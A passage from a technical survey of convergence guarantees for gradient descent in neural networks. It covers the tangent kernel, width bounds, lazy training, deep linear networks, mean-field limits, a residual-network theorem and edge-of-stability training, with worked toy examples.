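The PL constant at any point is therefore a² + b², the squared distance from the origin. It is zero at the saddle, so no single positive constant works for the whole landscape. But continuous-time gradient descent changes a at rate −b(ab − 1) and b at rate −a(ab − 1), so a² and b² change at the same rate and a² − b² stays fixed. Since a² + b² is always at least |a² − b²|, a run that starts at a = 0, b = 3 keeps its PL constant at 9 or more, and its loss at time t is at most ½e^(−18t).

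The run that converges to the saddle starts with a = −b, so a² − b² is zero and can't keep the run away from the saddle. Each step of finite size multiplies a² − b² by 1 − 2η²L, so when η is small, a run that starts with a nonzero difference loses this protection only slowly.

### The tangent kernel

For n training examples, write r for the vector of errors (each output minus its correct answer), and take the loss to be half the sum of their squares. Using the sum instead of the average only rescales the step size. Let J be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the network's output on each example. The gradient of the loss is then Jᵀr, and its squared length is rᵀKr, where

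K = JJᵀ

This n × n matrix is the neural tangent kernel, or tangent kernel for short. Its entries are the inner products of the output gradients for each pair of examples. If λ is its smallest eigenvalue, then

‖∇L‖² = rᵀKr ≥ λ‖r‖² = 2λL

So the smallest eigenvalue of K serves as the PL constant, with zero in place of L*. In the two-weight network, K is the single number a² + b².

Liu, Zhu and Belkin argue in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* that this condition should replace convexity in the theory of overparameterised networks, because the losses of these networks are generally not convex even very close to a minimum. Convexity fails there because the perfect fits form a curved surface. In the two-weight network, (1, 1) and (1.1, 1/1.1) both fit the example exactly, but the weights halfway between them multiply to about 1.0023.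 The loss at that midpoint is tiny but positive, whereas a convex loss would be zero there. The same happens however close together the two perfect fits are.

This argument gives no positive PL constant when a network has fewer parameters than training examples, because K then always has a zero eigenvalue. Some datasets also rule out zero loss altogether. For example, a language model can't predict ordinary text perfectly when the same words have different continuations. Liu and colleagues propose a relaxed condition for networks that are almost overparameterised, which has to hold only while the loss is above some threshold. They prove approximate convergence under this condition and conjecture that many large systems behave like overparameterised ones until training stops.

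### Why the kernel stays put in a wide network

To get a guarantee before training, someone has to show that the smallest eigenvalue of K will stay positive throughout the run. Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, did this for a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons, whose output is

(1/√m) Σ a_j max(0, w_j·x)

Each weight vector w_j starts with independent standard normal components, and each a_j is randomly 1 or −1. The inputs have length 1, no two of them are parallel, and the labels are bounded. In the main theorem, gradient descent trains the w_j and keeps the a_j fixed. A second theorem covers training both.

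In continuous time, the parameters move at velocity −Jᵀr. This changes the outputs at rate −JJᵀr, so the errors obey

r′ = −Kr

If the smallest eigenvalue of K never drops below some λ > 0, ‖r‖² falls at least as fast as e^(−2λt).

For this network, the entry of K for examples i and j is x_i·x_j times the fraction of neurons active on both. With enough random neurons, that fraction is close to (180° − θ)/360°, where θ is the angle between the two inputs. Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of K when every fraction equals this limit. It is positive because no two inputs are parallel, but similar inputs make it small. With two examples, λ₀ is 0.5 when the inputs are at right angles, about 0.035 when they are 10° apart, and about 0.003 when they are 1° apart. If the network is wide enough, the smallest eigenvalue of K at the start of training is at least ¾λ₀ with high probability.

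After that, K changes only when a neuron switches on or off for some example. Suppose no weight vector moves further than R. Neuron j can then switch on or off for example i only if w_j·x_i started between −R and R. This starting value has a standard normal distribution, so it falls in that range with probability less than 0.8R. Adding up the possible changes over all n² entries shows that the smallest eigenvalue of K stays above λ₀/2 if R is at most a small constant times δλ₀/n², where δ is the allowed probability of failure.

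The weight vectors stay this close if the network is wide. Because of the factor 1/√m in the output, each vector moves at a speed of at most √(n/m)‖r‖. While the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2, ‖r‖ decays exponentially, so the total distance is at most a constant times √(n/m)‖r(0)‖/λ₀. The starting error ‖r(0)‖ is typically about √n, so this bound is about n/(λ₀√m).

The argument may look circular, since the kernel stays well conditioned only if the weights stay close, and the weights stay close only if the kernel stays well conditioned. The way out is to consider the first moment at which some weight vector reaches distance R. The kernel was well conditioned until then, so the distance bound applies. If the network is wide enough for that bound to be less than R, the vector can't have reached R, and no such moment exists. Requiring n/(λ₀√m) to be below δλ₀/n², and keeping track of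 the failure probability, gives a width of order

n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared error then falls at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t). Each step of ordinary gradient descent with a step size η of order λ₀/n² multiplies the squared error by at most 1 − ηλ₀/2.

The theorem holds for any bounded labels, including random ones. Du and colleagues fitted networks to 1,000 random inputs with random labels, and found that wider networks converged faster and fewer of their neurons switched on or off. Those labels had no pattern to learn, so fitting training data in this way is not by itself evidence of how a network will perform on new data.

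### How wide is wide enough?

For 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, n⁶ is about 1.6 × 10²⁸ neurons, whereas GPT-3's layers are 12,288 wide. The full requirement is larger, even if the unstated constant is 1. The diagonal entries of the limiting kernel are all ½, so λ₀ can't exceed ½, and dividing by λ₀⁴ multiplies the width by at least 16. Allowing a 1% chance of failure multiplies it by another million. Reducing the squared error tenfold could also take 46 billion passes through the data, because with λ₀ = ½ the step size is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, again ignoring constants.

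Two groups extended the result to deep networks in 2018. Du, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, cover smooth activations. The width they require grows with the fourth power of the number of examples, and also exponentially with depth unless the network has residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, cover ReLU networks and SGD, and require a width polynomial in the number of examples and the depth. They acknowledge that their polynomials are large and may not apply in practice, and attribute most of the size to a worst-case treatment of ReLU's kinks.

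Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the requirement for deep ReLU networks by proving a larger lower bound on the gradient and a smaller upper bound on the length of the weights' path. The table compares the four results for full-batch gradient descent. D is the number of hidden layers, φ is the smallest distance between two inputs, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the relevant limiting kernel. The last column sets everything except n to 1.

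| Result | Network | Order of width | Width for n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | One hidden layer, ReLU | n⁶/λ⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁸ |
| Du and colleagues | Deep, smooth activations | 2^(O(D)) n⁴/λ⁴ | 6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Deep, ReLU | n²⁴D¹²/φ⁸ | 6 × 10¹¹² |
| Zou and Gu | Deep, ReLU | n⁸D¹²/φ⁴ | 4 × 10³⁷ |

The powers of n are not comparable, because λ usually shrinks as the dataset grows. For one hidden layer, Zou and Gu prove that λ₀ is at least a constant times φ/n². If we know only the distance between inputs, the n⁶/λ₀⁴ in the first row therefore becomes n¹⁴/φ⁴, or about 6 × 10⁶⁵ neurons, which is far more than Zou and Gu require. Allen-Zhu and colleagues raise a similar objection to the result for deep networks with smooth activations, because its proof shows that λ is positive but not how small it might be. The required width is larger for SGD, where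 Zou and Gu's bound for deep networks grows as n¹⁷ divided by the fourth power of the batch size, or about 3 × 10⁷¹ neurons for batches of 128.

Other proofs reduce the required width to a realistic function of n. *Demystifying the Global Convergence Puzzle of Learning Over-parameterized ReLU Nets* (2022) lists several quadratic and cubic bounds for networks with one hidden layer. *Stronger Convergence Results for Deep Residual Networks* (2019) obtains a width proportional to n for deep residual networks. *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (2021) requires only one wide layer in a deep ReLU network, whose width is linear, quadratic or cubic in n depending on the initialisation. A layer of 50,000 neurons is feasible, but the constants and data-dependent factors in the bounds must also be manageable.

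For classification, the width can be almost independent of the number of examples, n. The proofs assume a margin γ, meaning some unit-length change to the weights of the linearised network would put every example on the correct side of the decision boundary by at least γ. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, showed that a network with one hidden layer then needs a width that grows only as a power of log n. The margin also differs between real and random labels, so their theorem covers errors on new data.

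Convergence guarantees for deep networks can require very wide layers when the margin is small. For smooth activations, Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar (2025), in *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods*, require a width of at least a constant times (6ρ)^(6D+4), where D is the number of hidden layers and ρ is the distance from the starting weights to some weights that fit the data well. If the margin is 0.1, ρ may be 10 or more, and the guarantee then requires a width of about 10³⁹ neurons for three hidden layers. For ReLU networks, Li, Lei and colleagues, in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, reduce the width to about D¹⁶/γ⁸, ignoring logarithmic factors, where γ is the margin. This is still about 4 × 10¹⁵ for the same margin and depth.

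These classifiers use the logistic loss, a form of cross-entropy. In both results, the bound on the training loss after T steps is 1/(γ²T), up to constants and logarithmic factors. It approaches zero much more slowly than the exponentially decaying bound for squared error.

### Narrow networks with high-dimensional inputs

Chatterjee's conditions keep the smallest eigenvalue of K positive without requiring a wide network. The network can have any fixed width and depth, but the inputs must be linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. This is possible only if each input has at least as many components as there are training examples. The activation function must be smooth, strictly increasing, and equal to zero at zero.

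Training starts with the first layer's weights and all the biases at zero, positive weights in the other hidden layers, and large positive output weights. The network then outputs zero for every input, so the starting loss doesn't depend on the size of the output weights. The eigenvalue increases with the output weights because the gradient of the output with respect to a first-layer neuron's weights is the input x times a factor that grows with them. The terms in this factor can't cancel because the later weights are all positive. The inputs are linearly independent, so these gradients are independent across examples. Large enough output weights therefore make the PL constant large relative to the starting loss, which satisfies the local criterion.

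In the two-weight network, this means starting at a = 0 with a large b. Within distance R of that point, a² + b² is at least (b − R)². The starting loss is ½, so the criterion becomes R > 1/(b − R), which some R satisfies whenever b is above 2. Continuous-time gradient descent reaches a minimum from any non-zero b, so the criterion is conservative here.

In small experiments with two hidden layers of five neurons each, the loss fell exponentially from this start, while runs from ordinary random weights didn't consistently reach zero. Chatterjee also proves that an ordinary random start succeeds with positive probability, but the lower bound on that probability is exponentially small in the number of parameters after the first layer.

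The condition on the inputs is very restrictive. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so at most 3,072 of the 50,000 training images can be linearly independent. When the inputs are linearly independent, linear regression, whose loss is convex, can also fit any labels exactly. So the theorem covers only datasets that a much simpler model could fit. Chatterjee's paper makes no claim about datasets with far more examples than input dimensions, and the theorem doesn't cover SGD or performance on new data.

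### Measuring the kernel during training

Aich, Aich and Wade (2025), in *From Sublinear to Linear*, assume more about the run to avoid a width requirement that depends on n. Their PL constant is the smallest eigenvalue of K/n at the start, minus the most it could change within a region around the starting weights. If the constant is positive and the run stays inside the region, the loss converges exponentially to the lowest value in the region. The theorem assumes the run stays inside, whereas Du and colleagues prove it.

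They then measured these quantities in real training. A network with four hidden layers of 512 neurons learned to distinguish 3s from 8s in 11,982 handwritten digits over 250 steps of full-batch gradient descent with a step size of 0.001. On a fixed sample of 100 images, the smallest eigenvalue fell from 0.079 to 0.062, mostly in the first 15 steps, and then stayed about the same. The weights moved a total distance of only 0.17 from where they started.

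With 1,024 neurons per layer and the same step size, the run left the regime the theory covers. The weights moved 1.87, about ten times as far, and the smallest eigenvalue fell by 83%. Halving the step size reduced the movement to 0.16 and the fall to 26%. The run with the larger step size still trained reasonably well, reaching a loss of 0.065 compared with 0.049 at width 512, so the loss curve alone wouldn't have revealed that the guarantee no longer applied.

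The theory also explains little of the speed at which these networks learned. With a step size of 0.001, a PL constant of 0.062 guarantees a drop in the gap of only about 1.5% over all 250 steps. At width 512, the measured gap fell by about 1.5% at every step for most of the run. Even 0.062 is too high for all 11,982 images. Adding examples can't raise the smallest eigenvalue of K, so the smallest eigenvalue of K/n can be at most 0.062 × 100/11,982, or about 0.0005.

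Part of the discrepancy arises because Aich and colleagues measured the gap from the final loss instead of the unknown minimum, which makes the gap look smaller and its decay look faster. The errors probably also lay mostly along directions where K has much larger eigenvalues, while the worst-case bound must allow for errors entirely along the direction with the smallest eigenvalue.

They also trained a convolutional network on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images with mini-batch SGD. The squared gradient stayed large relative to the measured gap, as it would under a PL inequality, but the weights moved by about 2.1 and the network was too large for them to compute the kernel's eigenvalues. The run is consistent with the theory but doesn't test its main assumption.

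### Lazy training

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, object that networks covered by the wide-network proofs behave like linear models. They call this lazy training. Throughout the run, the network's output f stays close to its first-order approximation around the starting weights θ₀:

f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

This approximation is linear in θ, so its squared error is convex. The proofs for wide networks therefore rely on the problem being approximately convex. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and colleagues' finding that the landscape near a random start is "almost convex". It is also consistent with Liu and colleagues' result, because the set of perfect fits is still slightly curved at any finite width.

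Laziness comes from the scale of the output, which often depends on the width. Chizat and colleagues show that almost any smooth model becomes lazy if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large enough number. When the two-weight network starts at (1, 0), gradient descent ends at about (1.27, 0.79), so both weights change substantially. If the output is 100ab instead of ab, gradient descent ends at about (1.00005, 0.01). The first weight hardly changes, and the network acts like the linear model 100b.

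In a network with one hidden layer, dividing the sum over m neurons by √m makes training lazier as the network gets wider. Dividing by m instead avoids this and allows the network to learn features, and separate proofs cover that scaling.

In a lazy network, the gradients ∇f(x; θ₀) act as fixed features of the input, determined by the random starting weights, and training only adjusts how they are combined. When Chizat and colleagues made standard convolutional networks lazier, their performance on images fell until it was no better than that of some linear methods. They concluded that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of neural networks on difficult tasks. Taheri and colleagues show a provable difference between lazy and non-lazy training on a d-dimensional version of XOR. Existing guarantees for lazy networks need about d² examples, while a small network trained with a large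 step size, which moves the weights far from their starting point, learns the task from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors.

The theorems still explain how gradient descent can fit arbitrary labels on a non-convex loss, which was puzzling before 2018. Du and colleagues set out to explain only this, and the objection doesn't affect their proof. A developer who wanted to base a certificate on one of these theorems could make the network lazy by scaling up its output, but this would probably make it perform worse.

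Without conditions like these, the available guarantees are much weaker. *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (2026) gives the first convergence rate with no conditions on the initialisation, dataset, depth or width, but the convergence is to a stationary point, not to zero loss.

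## What is proved for networks that learn features?

Feature learning means the hidden neurons' responses to each input change substantially during training, which doesn't happen in a lazy network. The tangent kernel K changes with them, so a proof can't rely on K staying close to its starting value. Most proofs for this case simplify the network by removing its activation functions or making it infinitely wide. A theorem from June 2026 covers realistic architectures, including transformers, but it guarantees only that the gradient becomes small.

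### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, with no activation functions between them:

f(x) = W_N ⋯ W_2 W_1 x

A deep linear network can compute only linear functions, but its loss isn't convex and its hidden layers can change a great deal. The two-weight network is the smallest example. Suppose we train two copies of it side by side, with targets of 4 and 1, and start all four weights at 0.001. In continuous time, the first copy's product gets halfway to its target at time 1.9 and the second's at time 6.9, so the stronger pattern is learned first. By the end, the first copy's kernel, a² + b², is about four million times larger than at the start, so its training is far from lazy. According to the survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a deep linear network that starts further from the origin learns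 faster and learns all its patterns at once, and if it is wide enough its training is lazy.

Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that for deep linear networks, under mild conditions on the data, every local minimum of the squared error is a global minimum and every other stationary point is a saddle. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extends the result about local minima to any differentiable convex measure of error, provided every hidden layer is at least as wide as the input or the output, whichever is narrower.

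Kawaguchi also derived this result for ReLU networks, but only by assuming that each neuron switches on or off at random, independently of the inputs and weights. On average, this makes the network linear. Real ReLU neurons don't behave this way, so the result doesn't conflict with the bad local minima that Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie found.

The remaining difficulty is saddle points. With one hidden layer, every saddle is strict, meaning it has a direction of negative curvature, and *Convergence of Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks* (2021) proves that gradient descent reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point. With two or more hidden layers, some saddles have no negative curvature, as at the origin of the three-weight network, and the usual escape argument fails. The 2021 paper then proves only that the product of the weight matrices converges to the best matrix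 of some fixed rank. Nobody can tell in advance what that rank will be, and if it is too low, the loss stays above L*. For SGD on a regularised squared loss, *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks* (Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues, 2026) proves convergence to the set of stationary points with probability one.

### How long a deep linear network takes to train

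Even without bad minima, training can take exponentially long. *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2018) studies a chain of k single weights, each drawn at random with mean 0 and variance 1. If the draws are normal, each weight has an average size of about 0.8, so the product of 100 of them has an average size of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The gradient for each weight contains the product of all the others, so it is also tiny. Shamir proved that, with overwhelming probability, the number of steps grows exponentially with k. He also proved that starting every weight close to 1 doesn't help when the target is negative. Experiments with up to eight layers of 25 × 25 matrices suggest that the same can happen in wider networks.

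Enough width removes the problem. Du and Hu (2019), in *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, prove that gradient descent from a random normal start converges exponentially fast if every hidden layer has a width of order

N × r × κ³ × d

ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the best linear solution. Here N is the number of layers, r is the rank of the input data, d is the output dimension, and κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between inputs. For N = 10, r = 100, κ = 10 and d = 10, that is 10 million neurons per layer. The number of steps is then about the same as for linear regression. However, the proof works by keeping a kernel close to its starting value, so it belongs to the lazy regime. Starting with orthogonal matrices is another remedy. *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization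 in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks* (2020) shows that normal random starts need a width at least equal to the depth to avoid exponential time, and that orthogonal starts converge faster. In Shamir's chain, though, an orthogonal start sets every weight to 1 or −1, and training can then fail to converge at all.

Arora, Golowich and colleagues (2018), in *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, avoid large widths by restricting the starting weights instead. Their hidden layers need only be as wide as the smaller of the input and output. They assume whitened data, meaning that the input components are uncorrelated and have the same scale, so training amounts to making the product W = W_N ⋯ W_1 match a target matrix Φ. The layers must start approximately balanced, which in a chain of single weights means that all the weights have nearly the same size. W must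 also start close enough to Φ:

‖W − Φ‖ ≤ σ_min(Φ) − c

where σ_min(Φ) is the smallest singular value of Φ and c > 0 is a margin. Any matrix that satisfies this has singular values of at least c. As the loss falls, W gets closer to Φ and continues to satisfy it, so the gradient can't vanish until W = Φ. This gives a PL inequality along the path, and therefore exponential convergence. Arora and colleagues also show that training can fail if either starting condition is dropped.

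The theorem's constants are very conservative. In the three-weight network with target 1, starting each weight at about 0.794 gives a product of ½ and c = ½. The theorem then allows a step size of at most 6 × 10⁻⁷ and guarantees a hundredfold reduction in the loss after about 19 million steps. With a step size of 0.1, ten steps achieve the same reduction. A random start also often fails to meet the starting conditions. For a single output, a small random start satisfies the closeness condition about half the time, but Du and Hu point out that the probability is exponentially small when the input and output dimensions are large.

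*Global Convergence of Four-Layer Matrix Factorization under Random Initialization* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the first convergence proof for a deep linear network that starts from ordinary random weights and leaves the lazy regime. The proof applies to four square matrices with small random weights, a penalty that keeps the layers balanced, and a target whose singular values are all equal. With complex weights, gradient descent reaches a global minimum with high probability, in a number of steps polynomial in the matrix size. With real weights, the guaranteed probability is only about one half. In the continuous-time version with exactly balanced layers, the other half of the starts do fail, because the determinant of W has the wrong sign. To change the sign, W would first have to become singular, which can't happen in balanced training.

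### A layer as a distribution of neurons

For nonlinear networks with one hidden layer, Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, recover convexity by changing the variable. They use the network

(1/m) Σ a_j max(0, w_j·x)

which divides the sum over its m neurons by m instead of √m. To see why this leads to feature learning, suppose training has to change the output by 1 and all the neurons share the work equally. Dividing by √m, each neuron's own output has to change by only 1/√m, or 0.01 for 10,000 neurons. Dividing by m, each has to change by 1.

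The order of the neurons doesn't matter, so the distribution of their weights describes the layer completely. The network's output is the average of the neurons' outputs, which is linear in this distribution, so the squared error is convex in the distribution. For example, if a neuron with weights (a, b) multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct output for input 1 is 1, then a network fits perfectly if its neurons are all (1, 1) or all (−1, −1). Averaging the weights of these two networks makes every neuron (0, 0) and the output 0, whereas mixing their distributions equally gives a network with half its neurons of each kind, which still outputs 1.

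Gradient descent can't mix distributions freely, because it moves existing neurons continuously and can't delete one and create another elsewhere. It can get stuck, for instance if every neuron starts at (0, 0). The theorem therefore requires a starting distribution with neurons pointing in every direction, which takes infinitely many neurons. If the loss is above its minimum, adding neurons in some direction would reduce it. Some neurons already point close to that direction, and they grow. Their growth speeds up as they get larger, because doubling both a_j and w_j quadruples the neuron's output.

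Chizat and Bach prove that if the distribution converges, its limit is a global minimum, but they don't prove that it converges. Their proof is for continuous time and doesn't give a number of neurons or a training time. For ReLU, the weights have to be written slightly differently because of the kinks. Much smaller networks worked in their experiments. When a network with four ReLU neurons generated the labels, training failed with 5 neurons but succeeded with 10 and 100.

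Adding noise to the neurons' movements gives a convergence rate. *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2022) proves that infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer then converge exponentially fast, under a condition that ensures the noise mixes the neurons quickly. They converge to the minimum of the loss plus a penalty, proportional to the noise, for concentrating the neurons. For the networks to reach the minimum of the original loss, the noise must shrink in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the training time. At that rate, the noise at t = 1,000 would not fall to a tenth of its value until t = 10³⁰. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Uniform-in-time propagation of chaos for kinetic mean field Langevin dynamics*, add momentum and show that finite networks converge, up to a small error, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of neurons.

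### Infinite width with several layers

With several hidden layers, each inner weight connects a pair of neurons, so the output is no longer a linear function of a single distribution and the convexity argument fails. It also takes more care to keep every layer learning as the width grows. In 2020, Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out how each layer's starting weights and learning rate must scale with width to do this, and called their choice the maximal update parametrisation. Their theorems describe how infinitely wide networks train, but don't prove that the loss reaches its minimum. In 2025, Zixiang Chen and colleagues proved that if SGD converges in such a network, it converges to a global minimum, a conditional result like Chizat and Bach's.

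Cheng Gao and colleagues (2024) studied transformers in the limit where both width and depth go to infinity. They proved, under further assumptions, that continuous-time gradient descent with a small amount of weight decay gets close to a global minimum.

At the opposite extreme, *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) proves that, in its setting, two neurons trained in continuous time recover a target pair from almost every starting point. This result doesn't extend to all small networks, since Safran and Shamir found bad local minima with as few as six neurons.

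### A theorem that covers transformers

*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) studies finite networks with many nonlinear layers. Each layer except the last adds the output of a block to the layer's input. The blocks can be feedforward, convolutional or attention, with or without normalisation. These networks include pre-normalised transformers, which normalise the input to each attention and feedforward block. The activation functions must be analytic, so GELU and tanh qualify but ReLU does not.

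The theorem covers full-batch gradient descent on the squared error. For almost every starting point and any ε > 0, gradient descent with a small enough fixed step size reaches a gradient norm of at most ε. The weights may move far from where they started.

The proof replaces the fixed PL constant with one that changes at every step. Let μ_s be the smallest eigenvalue of K at step s, and let n be the number of training examples. Then

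‖∇L(θ_s)‖² ≥ (2μ_s/n) L(θ_s)

Wang shows that μ_s is positive at every step from almost every starting point. K has a positive smallest eigenvalue exactly when the output gradients for all the examples are linearly independent, and they are independent exactly when a certain sum of squared determinants is nonzero. This sum is an analytic function, so, as in Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar's proof, a single case where the gradients are independent proves that they almost always are. Wang constructs such a case for GELU neurons.

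A run could still start at a good point and step onto a bad one. Wang rules this out for almost every starting point by tracing the bad set backwards through the steps, as in proofs that training avoids saddle points. The argument works for all but finitely many step sizes.

The theorem assumes the inputs come from a distribution with a density, which rules out exact duplicates and other coincidences. A distribution over text made of tokens from a fixed vocabulary doesn't have a density, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to a language model's usual inputs.

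### Keeping the run in a bounded region

The descent lemma needs a smoothness constant, so Wang also has to show that the run stays in a bounded region where a finite β exists. This is the purpose of the dissipativity condition. For some stationary point θ*, not necessarily the one that training approaches, it requires

∇L(θ)·(θ − θ*) ≥ −ρ‖∇L(θ)‖²

at every θ within distance R of θ* where the gradient norm is above ε. If the loss is convex in that region, ρ = 0 works. A larger ρ allows the downhill direction to point away from θ*, but only by a limited amount.

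Each step can then increase the squared distance to θ* by at most η(2ρ + η)‖∇L‖². By the descent lemma, the squared gradient norms add up to at most 2L(θ_0)/η when η ≤ 1/β. If η is also at most 1, the run therefore stays within the distance R given by

R² = ‖θ_0 − θ*‖² + (4ρ + 2)L(θ_0)

Every loss with a continuous gradient satisfies the condition with ρ = R/ε, so the condition isn't a serious restriction. But this default value makes the region very large. With a starting loss of 10 and ε = 0.01, R is about 4,000. The constant β grows as some power of the region's size, so a larger region requires a smaller step size.

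For standard starting weights and a better-behaved ρ, Wang estimates that the allowed step size is proportional to 1/(1 + √(rN))^q, where N is the depth, r is the largest of the weight matrices' shorter sides, and q is an unspecified constant. The step size doesn't have to shrink as the widest layer grows, unlike in most lazy-regime proofs. But with r = 1,000 and N = 100, it is about 10⁻⁵ if q = 2 and 10⁻¹⁰ if q = 4, ignoring constants.

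Once the run is confined to a bounded region, the descent lemma alone shows that it reaches a small gradient, whether or not μ_s is positive. This takes at most 2L(θ_0)/(ηε²) steps, as in the general theory of smooth losses. With η = 10⁻⁵ and the other figures above, the bound is 20 billion passes through the data.

### What the changing constant adds

The positive values of μ_s give a separate bound on the loss. While the gradient norm is above ε, the loss after k steps is at most L(θ_0) times

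(1 − cμ_0)(1 − cμ_1) ⋯ (1 − cμ_{k−1})

where c = 2η(1 − ηβ/2)/n. If every μ_s is above some fixed positive number, this product shrinks exponentially. But Wang proves only that each μ_s is positive, and they may approach zero. If cμ_s takes the values ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the product never falls below ½. So the theorem gives no rate for reaching zero loss, and doesn't guarantee that training reaches it at all.

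The width requirement is much weaker than in the lazy regime, but still large. It is met if one feedforward block near the output has more than nd hidden neurons, where n is the number of training examples and d is the output dimension. The other layers can be narrow. For a million examples and d = 1,000, that is a billion neurons, whereas each feedforward block in GPT-3 has 49,152. Wang notes that the requirement may be stricter than necessary. The proof selects only n of the hidden neurons, which suggests that a million would be enough in this example.

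The theorem doesn't cover SGD, Adam, Muon, weight decay or learning-rate schedules, all of which Wang leaves for future work. It also doesn't cover cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models.

### Approaching a set without entering it

Wang also proves that every stationary point outside the bad set is a global minimum with zero loss. This follows from the inequality for μ_s, which implies that the loss is zero whenever μ_s is positive and the gradient is zero. From almost every start, the run never enters the bad set, but this doesn't guarantee that training reaches a global minimum. The parameters can still converge to a point in the bad set, just as 1, ½, ¼ and so on converge to zero without reaching it.

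Deep linear networks have a similar bad set. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a result that a stationary point is a global minimum if the product of the weight matrices has full rank and a saddle otherwise. In the two-weight network, the product lacks full rank only when ab = 0. The run that starts at (0.1, −0.1) never has ab = 0, but it converges to the saddle at the origin, where ab = 0. The set of starting points that converge to this saddle has zero volume because the saddle is strict.

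If the bad stationary point isn't a strict saddle, a large share of starts can converge to it. This can happen in a network that multiplies its input by the same weight θ three times and is trained on one example with input 1 and correct answer −1. The loss is ½(θ³ + 1)², with gradient 3θ²(θ³ + 1), and K = 9θ⁴. The global minimum is at θ = −1, and the bad set contains only θ = 0, where the loss is ½. With small enough steps, every run that starts above zero moves down towards zero but never reaches it. Starting from θ = 1 with η = 0.01, θ is about 0.003 after 10,000 steps. The gradient is then about 0.00003, and the loss is about ½.

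This network is too small for Wang's theorem, which also assumes that each layer has its own weights. But this example shows that a positive μ_s at every step and a bad set with no volume don't by themselves prevent this kind of failure. A proof of convergence to a global minimum would also have to show that the run stays some distance away from the bad stationary points, which Wang doesn't claim.

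The table lists the main theorems on networks outside the lazy regime, along with Du and Hu's for comparison.

| Result | Architecture | Width | Optimiser | Loss | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kawaguchi | Deep linear | Any | None (describes the landscape only) | Squared error | Every local minimum is global |
| Shamir | Chain of k weights | 1 | Gradient descent | Squared error, logistic and others | Number of steps exponential in k |
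| Du and Hu | Deep linear | Order N × r × κ³ × d | Gradient descent | Squared error | Global minimum, exponentially fast |
| Arora and colleagues | Deep linear | At least the smaller of input and output | Gradient descent | Squared error, whitened data | Global minimum, exponentially fast, from balanced starts close to the target |
| Luo and colleagues | Four-layer linear | Square matrices | Gradient descent | Squared error plus balancing penalty | Global minimum, with probability about ½ for real weights |
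| Chizat and Bach | One hidden layer | Infinite | Continuous-time gradient descent | Squared error or logistic | Global minimum, if training converges |
| *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* | One hidden layer | Infinite | Noisy continuous-time gradient descent | Convex loss plus concentration penalty | Minimum of the penalised loss, exponentially fast |
| Wang | Residual networks, including pre-normalised transformers | More than nd in one block | Full-batch gradient descent | Squared error | Gradient norm at most ε, from almost every start |

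## Do real training runs satisfy the assumptions?

Real training runs often violate the assumptions. Full-batch gradient descent usually runs at step sizes too large for the descent lemma to apply, and researchers have found negative curvature throughout the training of language models. Training still works, and a formula proved only for convex losses predicts how some language models respond to changes in the learning rate.

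### The edge of stability

The descent lemma requires a step size η below 2/β. For a particular run, it is enough that the sharpness (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian) stays below 2/η everywhere along the path. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) checked this in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* by measuring the sharpness during full-batch training.

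The sharpness tended to rise during training. Once it passed 2/η, the parameters swung back and forth along the sharpest direction, each swing larger than the last, until the loss jumped. The run would have diverged on a quadratic loss, but in the networks the sharpness stopped rising and hovered at or just above 2/η. The loss went up on some steps but kept falling over longer stretches. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability, and they found it in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a transformer language model.

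A small enough step size avoids the edge of stability, but training then takes far longer. When a VGG image classifier was trained on CIFAR-10 in a close approximation to continuous time, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. A step size that is stable throughout must therefore be below 2/2,227.6, or about 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at η = 0.16.

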